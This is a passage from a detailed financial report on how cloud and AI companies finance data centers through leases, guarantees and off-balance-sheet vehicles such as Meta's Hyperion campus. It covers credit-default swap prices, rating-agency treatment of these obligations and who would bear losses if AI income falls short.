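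CoreWeave's troubles coincided with record prices for credit-default swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia in October. Shares fell too, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index returned to its mid-May level, according to an article that Econbrowser quotes. Investors had evidently become more worried about AI in general, but they still distinguished sharply between a company that needs AI income to pay its lenders and companies with other income.

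### What else moves the prices

Banks buy much of the insurance because they have limits on how much they can lend to any one company. Suppose a bank may risk at most $5 billion on Meta and has already done so. If it wants to lend Meta another $1 billion, it can buy insurance on $1 billion of Meta's debt and stay within its limit. Enough banks doing this would raise the price of the insurance, even if nobody thought Meta had become riskier.

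The prices support this explanation. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) found that at most of the big cloud companies, the cost of default insurance has risen more than the spread on bonds. If fear of default were the only cause, the two should have risen by about the same amount. Demand for the insurance was strong enough by March 2026 that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft joined the main North American index of default insurance. A doubling of insurance prices therefore probably overstates how much more worried lenders have become.

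Not every kind of hedging is to blame. Dealers, the banks that buy and resell bonds, might insure newly issued bonds until they find buyers, but Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story* rejects that as the cause. BNY's figures fit Apollo's view. They show that dealers had sold more corporate bonds than they owned, so on balance they had no stock of bonds to insure. (The figures cover all corporate bonds, so dealers could still have held many from the cloud companies.)

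Few people trade this insurance, so its price is easier to move. According to MUFG, trading in insurance on seven AI companies reached about $31 billion in a quarter, or roughly $70 million per company per trading day. A bank that wants to insure a $1 billion loan could need as much insurance as typically trades in almost three weeks. *AI has taken over the CDS market* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that volumes have since grown, but that only a few companies account for the surge.

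Insurance on Oracle's debt has also become a convenient way to bet against AI spending in general. An investor worried about a private data-center developer's loans may buy insurance on Oracle if none is available on the developer. That raises the price of the insurance for reasons that have little to do with Oracle. But this can't fully explain the increase, because Oracle's bonds have fallen in price too. Those due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent on 4 December, which is very high for a company that S&P still rated investment grade.

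Comparing bonds in different currencies helps separate the effect of heavy borrowing from fear of default. If Alphabet defaulted, holders of its euro and dollar bonds would both lose money, so a change in its default risk should move both spreads. A PIMCO analysis that Advisor Perspectives (2026) published in August found that the same companies' spreads had been steadier in euros than in dollars, and attributes the difference to the much larger volume of new dollar bonds. MUFG similarly found that technology spreads in euros and sterling moved broadly with the rest of the market, while those in dollars had diverged from it.

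The reason bond prices fell matters more for Allianz's argument that lenders have noticed the hidden obligations than for its warning about losses. A pension fund that has to sell a bond at 96 cents on the dollar loses the same amount whether the price fell because of leases or because Amazon sold too many bonds.

### Investors who see little new in the hidden debt

Real Investment Advice's *Hidden Debt* (2026) considers Nikkei's count of $1.65 trillion in August and repeats the firm's earlier view that the problem is mainly Oracle's. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had recognised debt of only 0.18 to 0.51 times their equity, while Oracle's was about four times its equity. The four companies' spreads had stayed fairly flat, at or below the average for AA-rated bonds. The article argues that prices already include the obligations because bond investors read the notes to the accounts.

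Allianz Trade's own figures leave some room for doubt about Meta. Counting off-balance-sheet obligations raises Meta's debt from 0.36 to 2.08 times its equity, compared with about 1 at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon and more than 10 at Oracle. Yet in July, insuring Meta's debt against default cost only 19 basis points more than insuring Alphabet's or Amazon's. Investors may be right that Meta's advertising profits can cover its leases, but the low price of insurance alone doesn't prove it.

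The quarterly filings that followed Nikkei's count also raised the five companies' total by about $1 trillion. Prices reflect only what investors know or guess, and few are likely to have guessed that much. The cost of insuring Alphabet, Amazon and Meta debt against default reached record highs in October. Some of the increase may have been a delayed response to those filings, but it may equally have been general worry about AI, since CoreWeave was falling at the same time.

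Other evidence supports the calmer view. According to MUFG (2026), demand for the cloud companies' bonds still exceeded supply in July, at spreads close to the market average, even though bonds with terms of ten to 50 years made up more than half the value of the year's largest dollar deals. MSCI found that credit spreads reacted only modestly to the summer's fall in AI shares, although the two moved together much more closely after 21 July.

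BNY also saw "no immediate cause for alarm," but it attributed the narrow spreads to high Treasury yields, which let buyers earn a good total return on corporate bonds without demanding much extra for risk. An insurance company that needs to earn 6 percent may buy a bond that yields 6 percent and care little whether the spread is 80 basis points or 120. If BNY is right, narrow spreads reflect strong demand for income and are weak evidence that the borrowers are safe.

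BNY doubts that anyone would quickly replace those buyers if they lost interest. Many already own a lot of the cloud companies' debt. Foreign investors had slightly reduced their holdings of US investment-grade bonds in 2026, and more trades were failing to settle on time, which may mean dealers were struggling to handle the volume. BNY also thinks the Federal Reserve is unlikely to step in as it did in 2020.

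### Investors who expect credit to become a constraint

Insuring Alphabet's and Meta's debt against default costs more than their credit ratings would suggest, which Oxford Law Blogs takes as a sign that lenders see risks the ratings miss. It lists possible reasons for the gap, including the companies' hidden commitments and the chance that AI equipment becomes outdated long before the bonds mature. Banks' demand for insurance could produce the same gap, so the prices alone don't show which explanation matters more.

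Karoui expects the companies' bonds to lag behind their shares until borrowing levels off, and also names a reversal of AI spending as the top risk to markets and the economy, according to ION Analytics' *PIMCO multi-asset credit strategist on the AI infrastructure buildout versus adoption*. If both views are right, bondholders face risks either way, because more spending means more debt, while a sudden stop would threaten the income that is supposed to repay it.

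Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, is more optimistic about the companies but still cautious about their bonds. Brill (2026) calculates in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that the cloud companies' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by $323 billion. The added debt is therefore a light burden, equal to little more than one year of the added earnings. Including leases that have not yet begun, worth about $0.8 trillion after discounting, would raise it to almost four years' worth. That is still manageable, and the leased data centers should bring in earnings of their own. But earnings before depreciation leave out the cost of replacing chips, which may wear out within six years.

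Brill expects the companies to spend about $200 billion more than they take in during 2027 and to generate spare cash again by 2029. Until then they need to borrow, and Brill argues that the pace of building depends partly on finding willing lenders. Lenders have started to ask for faster repayment, stronger lease terms and data centers that are already finished. Invesco is holding back cash because Brill expects the bonds to get cheaper. Allianz warns of the same fall in prices, though Invesco has reason to hope for one because it is waiting to buy.

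Wider spreads would slow some companies much sooner than others. Alphabet has sold about $80 billion of bonds in 2026, and paying 50 basis points more on them would cost $400 million a year, about 1 percent of its operating cash flow for a single quarter. Oracle has sold $25 billion of bonds. The cost of insuring its debt has risen by almost two percentage points since mid-July, and paying that much more interest on another $25 billion of debt would cost about $500 million a year. Oracle's interest bill is already $1.4 billion a quarter, and its data centers cost more than its business brings in. In September, its chief financial officer declined to give a date for when that would change.

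## How rating agencies treat the obligations

The technology companies' leases and contracts have affected rating agencies' assessments far less than they affect the ratings from Allianz's models. S&P cut Oracle by one notch in July 2026, and on 30 October it changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. Meta's rating stayed at AA−, at least seven notches above the Ba that Allianz's models give it when they include the off-balance-sheet obligations.

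### From reported debt to adjusted debt

An agency starts with a company's loans and bonds, adds other obligations that work like debt, and divides the total by a year's earnings, usually before interest, tax and depreciation. Agencies call the result leverage, but Allianz uses that word for debt as a share of asset value, so "debt-to-earnings ratio" is clearer here.

For example, a company with $40 billion of bonds, a $10 billion liability for leases already running and annual earnings of $50 billion has a debt-to-earnings ratio of 1.0. It has also signed leases, worth $30 billion after discounting, on data centers that open next year. When they open, the ratio rises to 1.6 if earnings stay the same, but only to 1.3 if the data centers add $10 billion to annual earnings. The agency therefore has to forecast how much the data centers will earn.

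Moody's adds leases to debt when they commence and treats the rent as interest. In its February report, it put the leases not yet commenced at 113 percent of the five cloud companies' adjusted debt. They will probably add less than that once Moody's discounts the rents. A 25 percent discount would reduce the figure to about 85 percent. By mid-2026 the companies had signed enough new leases to raise that to about 140 percent of the same debt. Moody's expects higher earnings to offset some of the increase. It also points out that a company can't sell a leased data center or use it as collateral, which leaves the company with fewer options if business worsens.

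Purchase commitments are harder to classify. According to PPC Land, S&P included $13 billion of Oracle's purchase commitments, mostly for data-center power, in its debt calculation. An order for chips is less like a loan, but it still limits how quickly a company can cut its spending.

That loss of flexibility is the main concern in KBRA's August report. Six of the seven companies it covers, presumably all but Oracle, have lease-adjusted debt below 1.5 times earnings. KBRA's *AI Credit* puts the seven companies' capital spending at $574 billion through June 2026, about 2.4 times its level at the end of 2024. Their commitments grew even faster, from about 2.4 years of capital spending at the end of 2024 to 5.6 years by mid-2026.

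### Where Moody's and S&P differ

The two agencies disagree most clearly about Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana campus. Beignet Investor, a special purpose vehicle, borrowed $27.3 billion to build it and hired S&P to analyze the deal. S&P said it would normally treat a site this important to Meta as Meta's own, but it kept the vehicle's debt separate because Meta had enough freedom to leave. It also added nothing for Meta's residual value guarantee, because an outside appraisal put the campus's value well above the guaranteed amount, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

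Moody's is less willing to rely on the first lease term. It would probably adjust a company's debt if the company was likely to pay more than its reported lease liability, either by renewing the lease or under a guarantee. David Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting for Meta's Hyperion project was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Meta's auditor, EY, had called deciding whether to consolidate the vehicle "especially challenging" before accepting Meta's conclusion.

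The amount in dispute is about $27 billion. Meta's rent for the first four years is $12.3 billion, or roughly $11 billion discounted at 5 percent. If Meta stayed for the full 20 years at the same rent, the discounted total would be about $38 billion, so counting the renewals would add $27 billion to Meta's debt. Consolidating the vehicle would add its $27.3 billion of borrowing, and the guarantee starts at a maximum of about $28 billion. The three amounts are presumably similar because each reflects the cost of building the same campus.

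Meta probably earns more than $100 billion a year before interest, tax and depreciation, so $27 billion of extra debt would raise its debt-to-earnings ratio by about 0.25. S&P's limit for Meta's rating is 1.0. If the ratio starts low, one campus can't push Meta over that limit, but several similar deals could.

S&P does count the guarantee when it rates the campus's own bonds. It rated them A+, one notch below Meta, partly because Meta's guarantee protects the lenders, according to The Information's *S&P Takes on AI Debt Deals and Crypto Giants*. The two treatments are compatible because a guarantor can protect lenders without expecting to pay, as a parent does by co-signing a mortgage. The appraisal is the weak point, because a fall in demand for AI would lower the campus's value and also give Meta a reason to leave.

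S&P probably adds most of Oracle's future leases to the company's debt in later years, as they start, which is close to how Moody's treats leases that have not begun. PPC Land reports that S&P added $260 billion of these leases to Oracle's debt, which would be stricter than Moody's approach if S&P counted them all now. Oracle already owes well over $100 billion, so its debt would then be around $400 billion. S&P forecasts a debt-to-earnings ratio of around 4.5 for Oracle's fiscal year ending in May 2027. With $400 billion of debt, that ratio would require earnings of almost $90 billion a year, far more than Oracle makes.

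| | Moody's | S&P |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | Adds them when they start | Added to Oracle's debt, but probably not all at once |
| Likely renewals | May add them, case by case | Accepts that Meta is free to leave Hyperion |
| Residual value guarantees | May add the likely payment | Adds nothing for Hyperion while its appraised value is high enough |
| Other guarantees | Adds their fair value if it is large enough to matter | Decides case by case |

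Moody's also complains that companies publish too little for an outsider to calculate these adjustments. In its annual report for 2025, Meta gives the guarantee's starting threshold and says a payment is not probable, but doesn't estimate how much it might have to pay. To estimate that amount, an analyst has to value a specialized campus in rural Louisiana without Meta's figures.

So far the disagreement has had no visible effect on Meta's rating. In February Moody's rated Meta Aa3, equivalent to S&P's AA−. Both agencies have said they may change how they treat such deals.

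### Ratings and outlooks

The S&P column uses ratings that The DESK reported in the spring of 2026, updated for Oracle and Meta. The Moody's ratings are from its February report. The last column gives the grades from Allianz's models before and after adding the off-balance-sheet obligations. A dash marks a missing rating.

| | S&P | Moody's, February 2026 | Allianz's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA, stable | Aaa, stable | Aaa, then A |
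| Alphabet | AA+, stable | Aa2, stable | – |
| Amazon | AA, stable | A1, positive | – |
| Meta | AA−, negative | Aa3, stable | Baa, then Ba |
| Oracle | BBB−, stable | Baa2, negative | Below its official rating |
| SpaceX | – | – | Below its official rating |
| Apple | Below AAA | – | – |
| Nvidia | Below AAA | – | – |

The Information said in late 2025 that Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson were the only companies rated triple A, and the entries for Apple and Nvidia are inferred from that. SpaceX was still investment grade in late November.

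S&P's negative outlook on Meta is the main change since the Allianz study. A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating within two years, and a one-notch cut would still leave Meta well inside investment grade, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P thinks Meta's debt-to-earnings ratio could pass the limit of 1.0 as early as 2027, up from about 0.1 in 2025. Estrada (2026), in *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*, attributes the increase largely to Meta's decision to lease data centers.

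The $30 billion of bonds that Meta sold in October 2025 equaled about 0.3 times its yearly earnings, so S&P must have subtracted some of Meta's cash from its debt to get its ratio of 0.1. Spending that cash raises the ratio just as new debt does. S&P expects Meta to spend $132 billion more than its business brings in from 2026 through 2028, with more than half of the shortfall in 2027.

S&P also doubts that Meta can earn as much from AI as its rivals, which rent computing capacity to AI developers and other businesses. Meta is relying instead on better advertising tools and new apps. Meta disagrees with S&P and told Fortune that its AI investments are already increasing engagement and improving returns for advertisers.

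Oracle has much less room than Meta. S&P could cut Oracle's rating again, this time to junk, if it expected the ratio to stay above 4.5, which is about the level it forecasts for fiscal 2027. *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026) argues that Oracle should already be rated junk. S&P's case for BBB− depends on its forecast that Oracle's cash deficit will peak at nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027 and disappear by 2029, and on its belief that Oracle will sell more shares if necessary to protect its rating.

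Alphabet and Microsoft are far from the levels at which S&P would downgrade them, according to *AI*, an August report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

### Why the models give lower grades

Rating agencies consider what a company sells, who buys it and what managers could do in a crisis. Allianz's models use debt and share prices, so these factors affect the models' results only to the extent that they affect the share price.

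Rating agencies consider business risks as well as debt, so they can lower a company's rating even if its debt hasn't changed. S&P's downgrade of Oracle illustrates two such risks. The first is Oracle's shift toward cloud infrastructure, which brought in 27 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026 and which S&P expects to bring in almost 60 percent by fiscal 2028. Oracle would then depend less on business software, which provides steady income without large investments. The second is its reliance on OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted revenue. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might have to keep paying rent on data centers or find new tenants on worse terms.

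For Meta, the same approach produces a higher grade than the models do. Its advertising business makes large profits, and its managers can sell shares or cut spending they haven't yet committed to. Each contract they sign reduces that freedom, so KBRA's concern about flexibility supports Allianz's view even though KBRA describes the companies' finances as strong.

Agencies also try to look past short-term market movements. A few weeks of volatile share prices can lower the grade a model assigns, while S&P took a year to move from a negative outlook on Oracle to a downgrade. But S&P admitted in July that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments" that Oracle needed to make. It had forecast $60 billion of capital spending for fiscal 2027, and Oracle then announced $90 billion to $95 billion.

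S&P has also revised its forecasts for the other companies. In the spring it expected the five cloud companies' capital spending to reach $1 trillion by 2029. By August it expected the five and SpaceX to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027, an increase too large for SpaceX alone to explain. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow at all six in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will grow faster in 2028 while spending growth slows, and the high ratings depend on something like that happening.

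The agencies' ratings also call for caution because the companies they rate usually pay for them. According to The Information, rating analysts stayed optimistic about telecom equipment makers after the telecom bust had begun, and the agencies later gave top ratings to mortgage securities full of risky loans. The gap of seven or more notches at Meta is therefore weak evidence that the models are wrong, although their result for Meta looks too harsh even without counting its leases.

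Credit ratings can't show whether bondholders could lose money without a default, which is Allianz's main claim. Moody's states in its legal notice that credit ratings do not address "market value risk, or price volatility".

### Debt that S&P can't see

At a roundtable in London on 19 October, Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, said it was safe to assume that there was more debt "out there that we are not seeing". *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026) reports that he was talking about deals in which large technology companies in effect guarantee data centers or smaller AI companies. S&P may not know about such a promise if the large company doesn't report it and S&P doesn't rate the deal. Habib had no estimate of the amount.

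David Tsui, who leads S&P's technology ratings, made a similar point to The Information in late 2025. "We only get to see what comes to us," he said, adding that S&P could not see inside OpenAI. Private lenders finance many AI projects without asking for a public rating.

Known guarantees are a small part of the totals, but one deal, Nvidia's for the Ohio campus, almost doubled the amount that seven companies had disclosed. Any count based on company filings, including Allianz's, could therefore miss a large amount even if it has no errors.

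Moody's warned in September that investors should watch how fast the commitments grow each quarter as well as their size, according to All-Weather Media. It also said not all of the commitments would lead to payments. On 30 November it forecast that the five cloud companies and CoreWeave would spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027 and rely more on debt, which would increase the risk to banks, private credit funds and other lenders, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026) ("Moody's: six US cloud providers' AI spending may top $1 trillion next year, with financing risk shifting to lenders").

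Habib did not think the hidden debt, or the fall in AI-related bond prices that autumn, required S&P to change any ratings. He said the biggest risk to the large companies' ratings was that the profits they expected might not arrive. He would change his view if their spending became unsustainable, for example because they invested even more or competition became too intense. Eleven days later S&P put Meta on negative outlook, citing its spending and its uncertain income from AI.

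In early December S&P said it expected lenders to become more selective in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). It thought credit would remain available, but weaker borrowers might pay more and lose access sooner.

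## Who would bear the losses if AI income falls short

When Meta promises to pay rent on a data center for years, it takes on much of the risk that the landlord's lenders would otherwise carry. If Meta then doesn't need the building, its shareholders lose first, and the lenders lose only if Meta can't pay. Oracle has made similar promises but has much less money to back them.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

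In October 2025 Meta and funds run by Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to own Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana campus. Blue Owl specializes in private credit, which is lending outside the banks and public bond markets. The funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent, according to Meta (2025). They share development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportion. That sum covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, so Meta presumably has to buy the chips separately.

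Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and the Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, of which Meta received about $3 billion. The special purpose vehicle Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds, which yield 6.58 percent, as Lichtenberg notes. The interest is about $1.8 billion a year. Blue Owl's share of the development costs is about $21.6 billion, so much of the remaining $5.7 billion from the bonds probably goes to interest until Meta starts paying rent.

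According to *Study*, findvalue23's blog post on S&P's analysis of the deal, the rent starts on 1 June 2029 and runs for up to five four-year periods. Meta has to pay the full rent even if the builders are late, although it gets credits that it recovers gradually. It also pays any costs above 105 percent of the budget. If the $27 billion campus ended up costing $30 billion, the two owners would share the first $1.35 billion of the overrun and Meta would pay the other $1.65 billion.

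Meta's rent for the first four years averages about $3.1 billion a year. If the vehicle repays its debt in equal installments over 20 years of rent, it needs

$$\frac{27.3 \times 0.0658}{1 - 1.0658^{-20}} \approx \$2.5\text{ billion a year}$$

The rent covers the debt payments and leaves about $0.6 billion a year for running costs and the owners. On this schedule, the vehicle would still owe $24.2 billion after four years and $8.5 billion after 16.

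Meta can decline to renew its lease at the end of each four-year period. Its residual value guarantee covers the first 16 years, which include all four renewal dates. If Meta renews at the last of these, in 2045, the final four years of rent pay off the debt. The table shows what could happen at the first renewal date, assuming the guarantee threshold has fallen from about $28 billion to $26 billion by then.

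| In 2033 | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Left for the venture's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta renews | $3.1 billion a year | $2.5 billion a year | $0.6 billion a year, before running costs |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $30 billion | Nothing | $24.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $15 billion | $11 billion | $24.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Meta leaves and the campus is worthless | $26 billion | $24.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
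| The same, but Meta is bankrupt and pays 40 percent of what it owes | $10.4 billion | $10.4 billion | Nothing |

Lenders lose money only in the last row, where they are $13.8 billion short. If the campus loses value while Meta stays, the rent continues and the venture's owners, including Meta, bear the loss. The lenders' main legal risk is that the guarantee pays only "if certain conditions are met", so a dispute over those conditions could delay or reduce the payment.

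Meta puts its maximum exposure over the life of the deal at $45.95 billion, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). The first four years of rent and the guarantee account for about $40.3 billion. Most of the rest is probably Meta's $5.4 billion share of the development costs.

The bonds rose by about 10 points when trading began, which gave the buyers a paper gain of about $2.7 billion. The rise suggests that Meta had offered more interest than it needed to. The buyers would lose about $2.7 billion if the bonds fell by 10 points.

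The guarantee adds risk for holders of Meta's ordinary bonds. In a slump, Meta might have to pay billions to the Hyperion vehicle, whose lenders also have a claim on the campus, while the ordinary bondholders could rely only on Meta's remaining cash and business. Meta repeated the structure in July 2026 with the asset manager BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. That deal includes $12.5 billion of debt, four-year leases and a guarantee threshold of about $13 billion that falls over time, according to Meta. The two thresholds start at a combined $41 billion, more than nine months of Meta's operating income at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. A fall in demand that made Meta want to leave one campus would probably make it want to leave the other too, and would lower the value of both.

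### PIMCO's part in the deal

PIMCO, the bond investor that Allianz owns, bought some of the Hyperion debt. In its announcement, Meta named PIMCO as a buyer alongside "select other bond investors" but gave no amount. Press reports say PIMCO took a large share. Its being the only buyer named suggests this is right but doesn't prove it. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025), so PIMCO and the other buyers together bought at most about $24 billion.

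The Allianz group warned investors about hidden obligations after its own asset manager, PIMCO, had financed one of the best-known examples. The group has conflicting interests, because a warning that lowers the price of Meta's debt could also lower the value of PIMCO's Hyperion bonds, most of which it probably holds for clients. This makes the warning somewhat more credible, since bondholders usually want others to think their bonds are safe.

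But Allianz and PIMCO also buy new bonds, and they earn more if spreads widen before they buy. According to IFR, Hyperion paid investors more than Meta's ordinary bonds of similar maturity. Investors persuaded that ordinary technology bonds pay too little may therefore turn to private deals like Hyperion, which PIMCO is well placed to arrange for its clients.

These interests hardly affect the $2.6 trillion figure, because other organizations reached similar totals from the same filings. They matter more for Allianz's judgement that lenders earn too little, which depends on the models it chose and is harder for outsiders to check.

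### How others borrow against a large company's promise

Hyperion closely matches the typical deal that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) described in March 2026. In such a deal, investors set up a vehicle, put in some of their own money and borrow the rest by selling debt privately. The cloud company takes a minority stake, signs long leases or reserves capacity, and may add guarantees. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work like debt but mostly stay off the cloud company's balance sheet.

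A supplier can also borrow against a contract with a big technology company. For example, a memory maker could use a firm $10 billion order from Alphabet to borrow $4 billion from a bank for a new factory. If Alphabet later needs less memory but pays anyway, the bank is safe and Alphabet's shareholders bear the cost. If the memory maker agrees to a smaller order to keep a good customer, it still owes the bank $4 billion.

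*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS paper, reported in October that a rising share of spending on AI infrastructure relies on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. It traces how vehicles turn cloud companies' leases into rated debt, according to a summary of the paper by Universal Asset Owners. A lender can easily underestimate the resulting concentration of risk. A fund that has lent to ten data centers in ten states looks well diversified, but if Oracle rents all ten, the fund depends mostly on Oracle.

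| Who could lose | What they typically hold | How a loss could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit funds | Loans to vehicles and smaller AI companies | The tenant stops paying, or the vehicle can't replace an expiring loan |
| Insurers and pension funds | Bonds of cloud companies and vehicles, and stakes in private credit funds | Prices fall, or a tenant and its guarantee both fail |
| Banks | Credit lines to vehicles and loans to private credit funds | Vehicles draw on their credit lines in a crisis, or funds can't repay |

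The BIS says trouble could spread through refinancing problems at the vehicles, private lenders suddenly becoming less willing to lend, or payments under guarantees. Refinancing can cause a loss even if the tenant pays on time. Suppose a vehicle leases out a building for 15 years but finances it with a five-year loan of $8 billion at 6 percent, which means $480 million a year in interest. If new lenders charge 9 percent in year five, the interest rises to $720 million while the rent stays the same. The owners may have to put in more money or hand the building to the lenders.

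### A few customers behind many of the contracts

Oracle's lenders depend heavily on OpenAI, which accounts for roughly $320 billion of Oracle's contracted revenue. If Oracle's $260 billion of future leases run for 15 years on average, Oracle will owe about $17 billion a year in rent whether or not OpenAI pays.

OpenAI reportedly missed a revenue goal before Oracle's shares fell in early December 2026. That is different from missing a payment, since OpenAI can also pay from money it raises from investors. But if it eventually paid Oracle 20 percent less than it has promised, Oracle would lose about $64 billion of revenue, more than 11 times its current yearly interest bill. Oracle could rent the computers to someone else, but in a slump it would compete with every other cloud company that had lost a customer, so the new rent would probably be lower.

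Oracle's shareholders would take the first loss, and the price of its bonds would fall. The developers that own the buildings, and the funds and banks that lent to them, would be safe as long as Oracle kept paying. But they depend on Oracle rather than on a large, diversified company like Microsoft, so their risk is considerably higher than that of Hyperion's lenders. CoreWeave's lenders face a similar problem, and they depend on a company even weaker than Oracle.

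Many AI companies have also invested in their own customers or suppliers. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular relationships among AI firms* that 55.2 percent of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. Of the deals between AI companies, 16.1 percent were circular, meaning that the investor and the recipient also had a supply relationship, but these deals accounted for 46.4 percent of the money. The average circular deal was therefore about four and a half times as large as the average of the other deals between AI companies.

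Frost and colleagues see good business reasons for such deals. A company can secure chips or computing capacity it badly needs, and a supplier may know more than outside investors about a customer's prospects. But the deals make real demand hard to judge. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends all of it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for AI.

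The International Monetary Fund (IMF) measured some of these links in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. According to The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), the IMF found 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023 in which financially weaker AI companies received about $300 billion of equity, mainly from the large cloud companies, and about $650 billion of debt. In return, they promised to spend about $1.4 trillion on cloud services and chips. Even if the weaker companies put all $950 billion toward those promises, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors, plus money for staff and other bills.

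A cloud company that invests in an AI developer that is also its customer can lose twice if the developer runs out of money, because its stake loses value and the revenue it expected disappears. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. The cloud company's lenders may have counted on both the stake and the revenue.

The IMF also found that the large cloud companies' share of new investment-grade corporate bonds worldwide rose from about 0.5 percent in 2024 to nearly 10 percent in 2026, so ordinary bond funds now hold much more of this risk. Since April, the companies' spreads had widened by about 30 basis points more than those of investment-grade companies overall. On a ten-year bond with a duration of 8, that extra widening means a loss of about 2.4 percent relative to other corporate bonds. So part of the price fall that Allianz warns of had already happened, although heavy borrowing probably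 explains some of it.

### The comparison with the dot-com and subprime periods

In November the European Central Bank (ECB), which counted more than $4 trillion of commitments, wrote that the rapid move to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". Its review includes *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026), by Puga and five ECB colleagues. Lichtenberg's account of it lists five similarities to 2008: obligations that work like debt but don't appear as debt, revenue that returns to whoever paid it, ratings that bond investors may not believe, loans that last longer than the assets they financed, and borrowing that builds up outside the banks.

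The off-balance-sheet vehicles used to finance AI resemble the ones banks used before 2008. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from such vehicles onto its balance sheet to avoid downgrades and fire sales. But those vehicles had bought long-term assets with short-term loans, so they constantly needed new loans and failed when lenders stopped lending. Hyperion's lenders, by contrast, committed their money for many years and can't ask for it back early. The ECB therefore expects that, if earnings disappoint, the debt would "gradually be recognised on balance sheets".

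Trouble develops more slowly when a loan outlasts the assets it paid for. Chips financed with a ten-year loan may be obsolete after five years, with half the loan still outstanding. At Hyperion, the debt pays for buildings and power systems that should last for decades, so Meta bears most of the risk on the chips. Lenders to companies that borrow against their chips are much more exposed.

Circular revenue is probably the closest match, and it resembles the dot-com period more than subprime mortgages. Around 2000, telecom equipment makers lent money to customers and booked the resulting orders as sales. Many of those customers then failed. The ECB criticizes chip makers that finance their buyers for the same reason. It adds that some of Alphabet's and Amazon's reported income comes from marking up their stakes in Anthropic, so a fall in Anthropic's value would directly reduce their profits.

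The biggest difference from the subprime and dot-com busts is the borrowers. Subprime lenders depended on households with weak credit and little spare income, and many dot-com companies never made a profit. Hyperion's lenders depend on Meta, whose reported revenue rose 26 percent to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025 Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, said the situation was not directly comparable with the dot-com bubble because companies were healthier, the Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV reported.

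That judgement needs some updating because Meta has less room for a mistake than it had when it signed the Hyperion leases. Its costs grew 68 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin fell from 40 to 20 percent. Legal penalties explain part of this, so AI was not the only cause. The weakest companies in the chain, such as CoreWeave, look much more like dot-com borrowers than Meta does.

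The amounts are also hard to compare. Subprime mortgages came to about $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9 percent of US GDP, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. Allianz's $2.6 trillion is larger in dollars but only about 8 percent of US GDP today. Unlike the mortgages, much of it consists of future orders that nobody has yet lent money for.

Lenders can lose a lot of money even when a technology succeeds. The internet transformed the economy, but many people who had lent to telecom companies in 1999 still lost money. 潇湘 (2026), in *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* ("After the Fed's warning, the ECB adds its own"), quotes the ECB warning that even if AI succeeds, a boom built on credit is likely to lead to overcapacity, wasted investment and credit losses. The same article reports that nearly all participants in the Federal Reserve's October meeting discussed the risk of disappointing returns on AI investment.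 Most of them noted that AI debt was growing fast, largely through complex and opaque structures.

### Warnings to Dutch pension funds and Austrian companies

Allianz Trade's Johan Geeroms told Dutch pension funds, insurers and other investors to look beyond official balance sheets and credit ratings. According to Analist.nl, he said the pension funds are "up to their ears" in American technology companies and face a sharp fall in prices if markets start to count the hidden contracts in full. He added that he was not claiming pensions would be in danger tomorrow.

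The warning covers shares as well as bonds. Allianz may be right that bondholders earn too little for their risk, but most pension funds probably have far more to lose on their shares. For example, a hypothetical Dutch fund with €100 billion might hold €15 billion of US technology shares and €1 billion of the same companies' bonds. It would lose €4.5 billion if the shares fell by 30 percent, and about €80 million if spreads on the bonds widened by one percentage point, assuming the bonds have a duration of 8.

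Acredia warns Austrian companies about their reliance on the large US cloud providers. A provider under financial pressure could raise its prices or postpone new capacity. Neither would be recorded as a credit loss, but an Austrian manufacturer would have little choice but to pay more or wait. Suppliers of data center equipment would lose orders if construction slowed.

### The case that losses would stay contained

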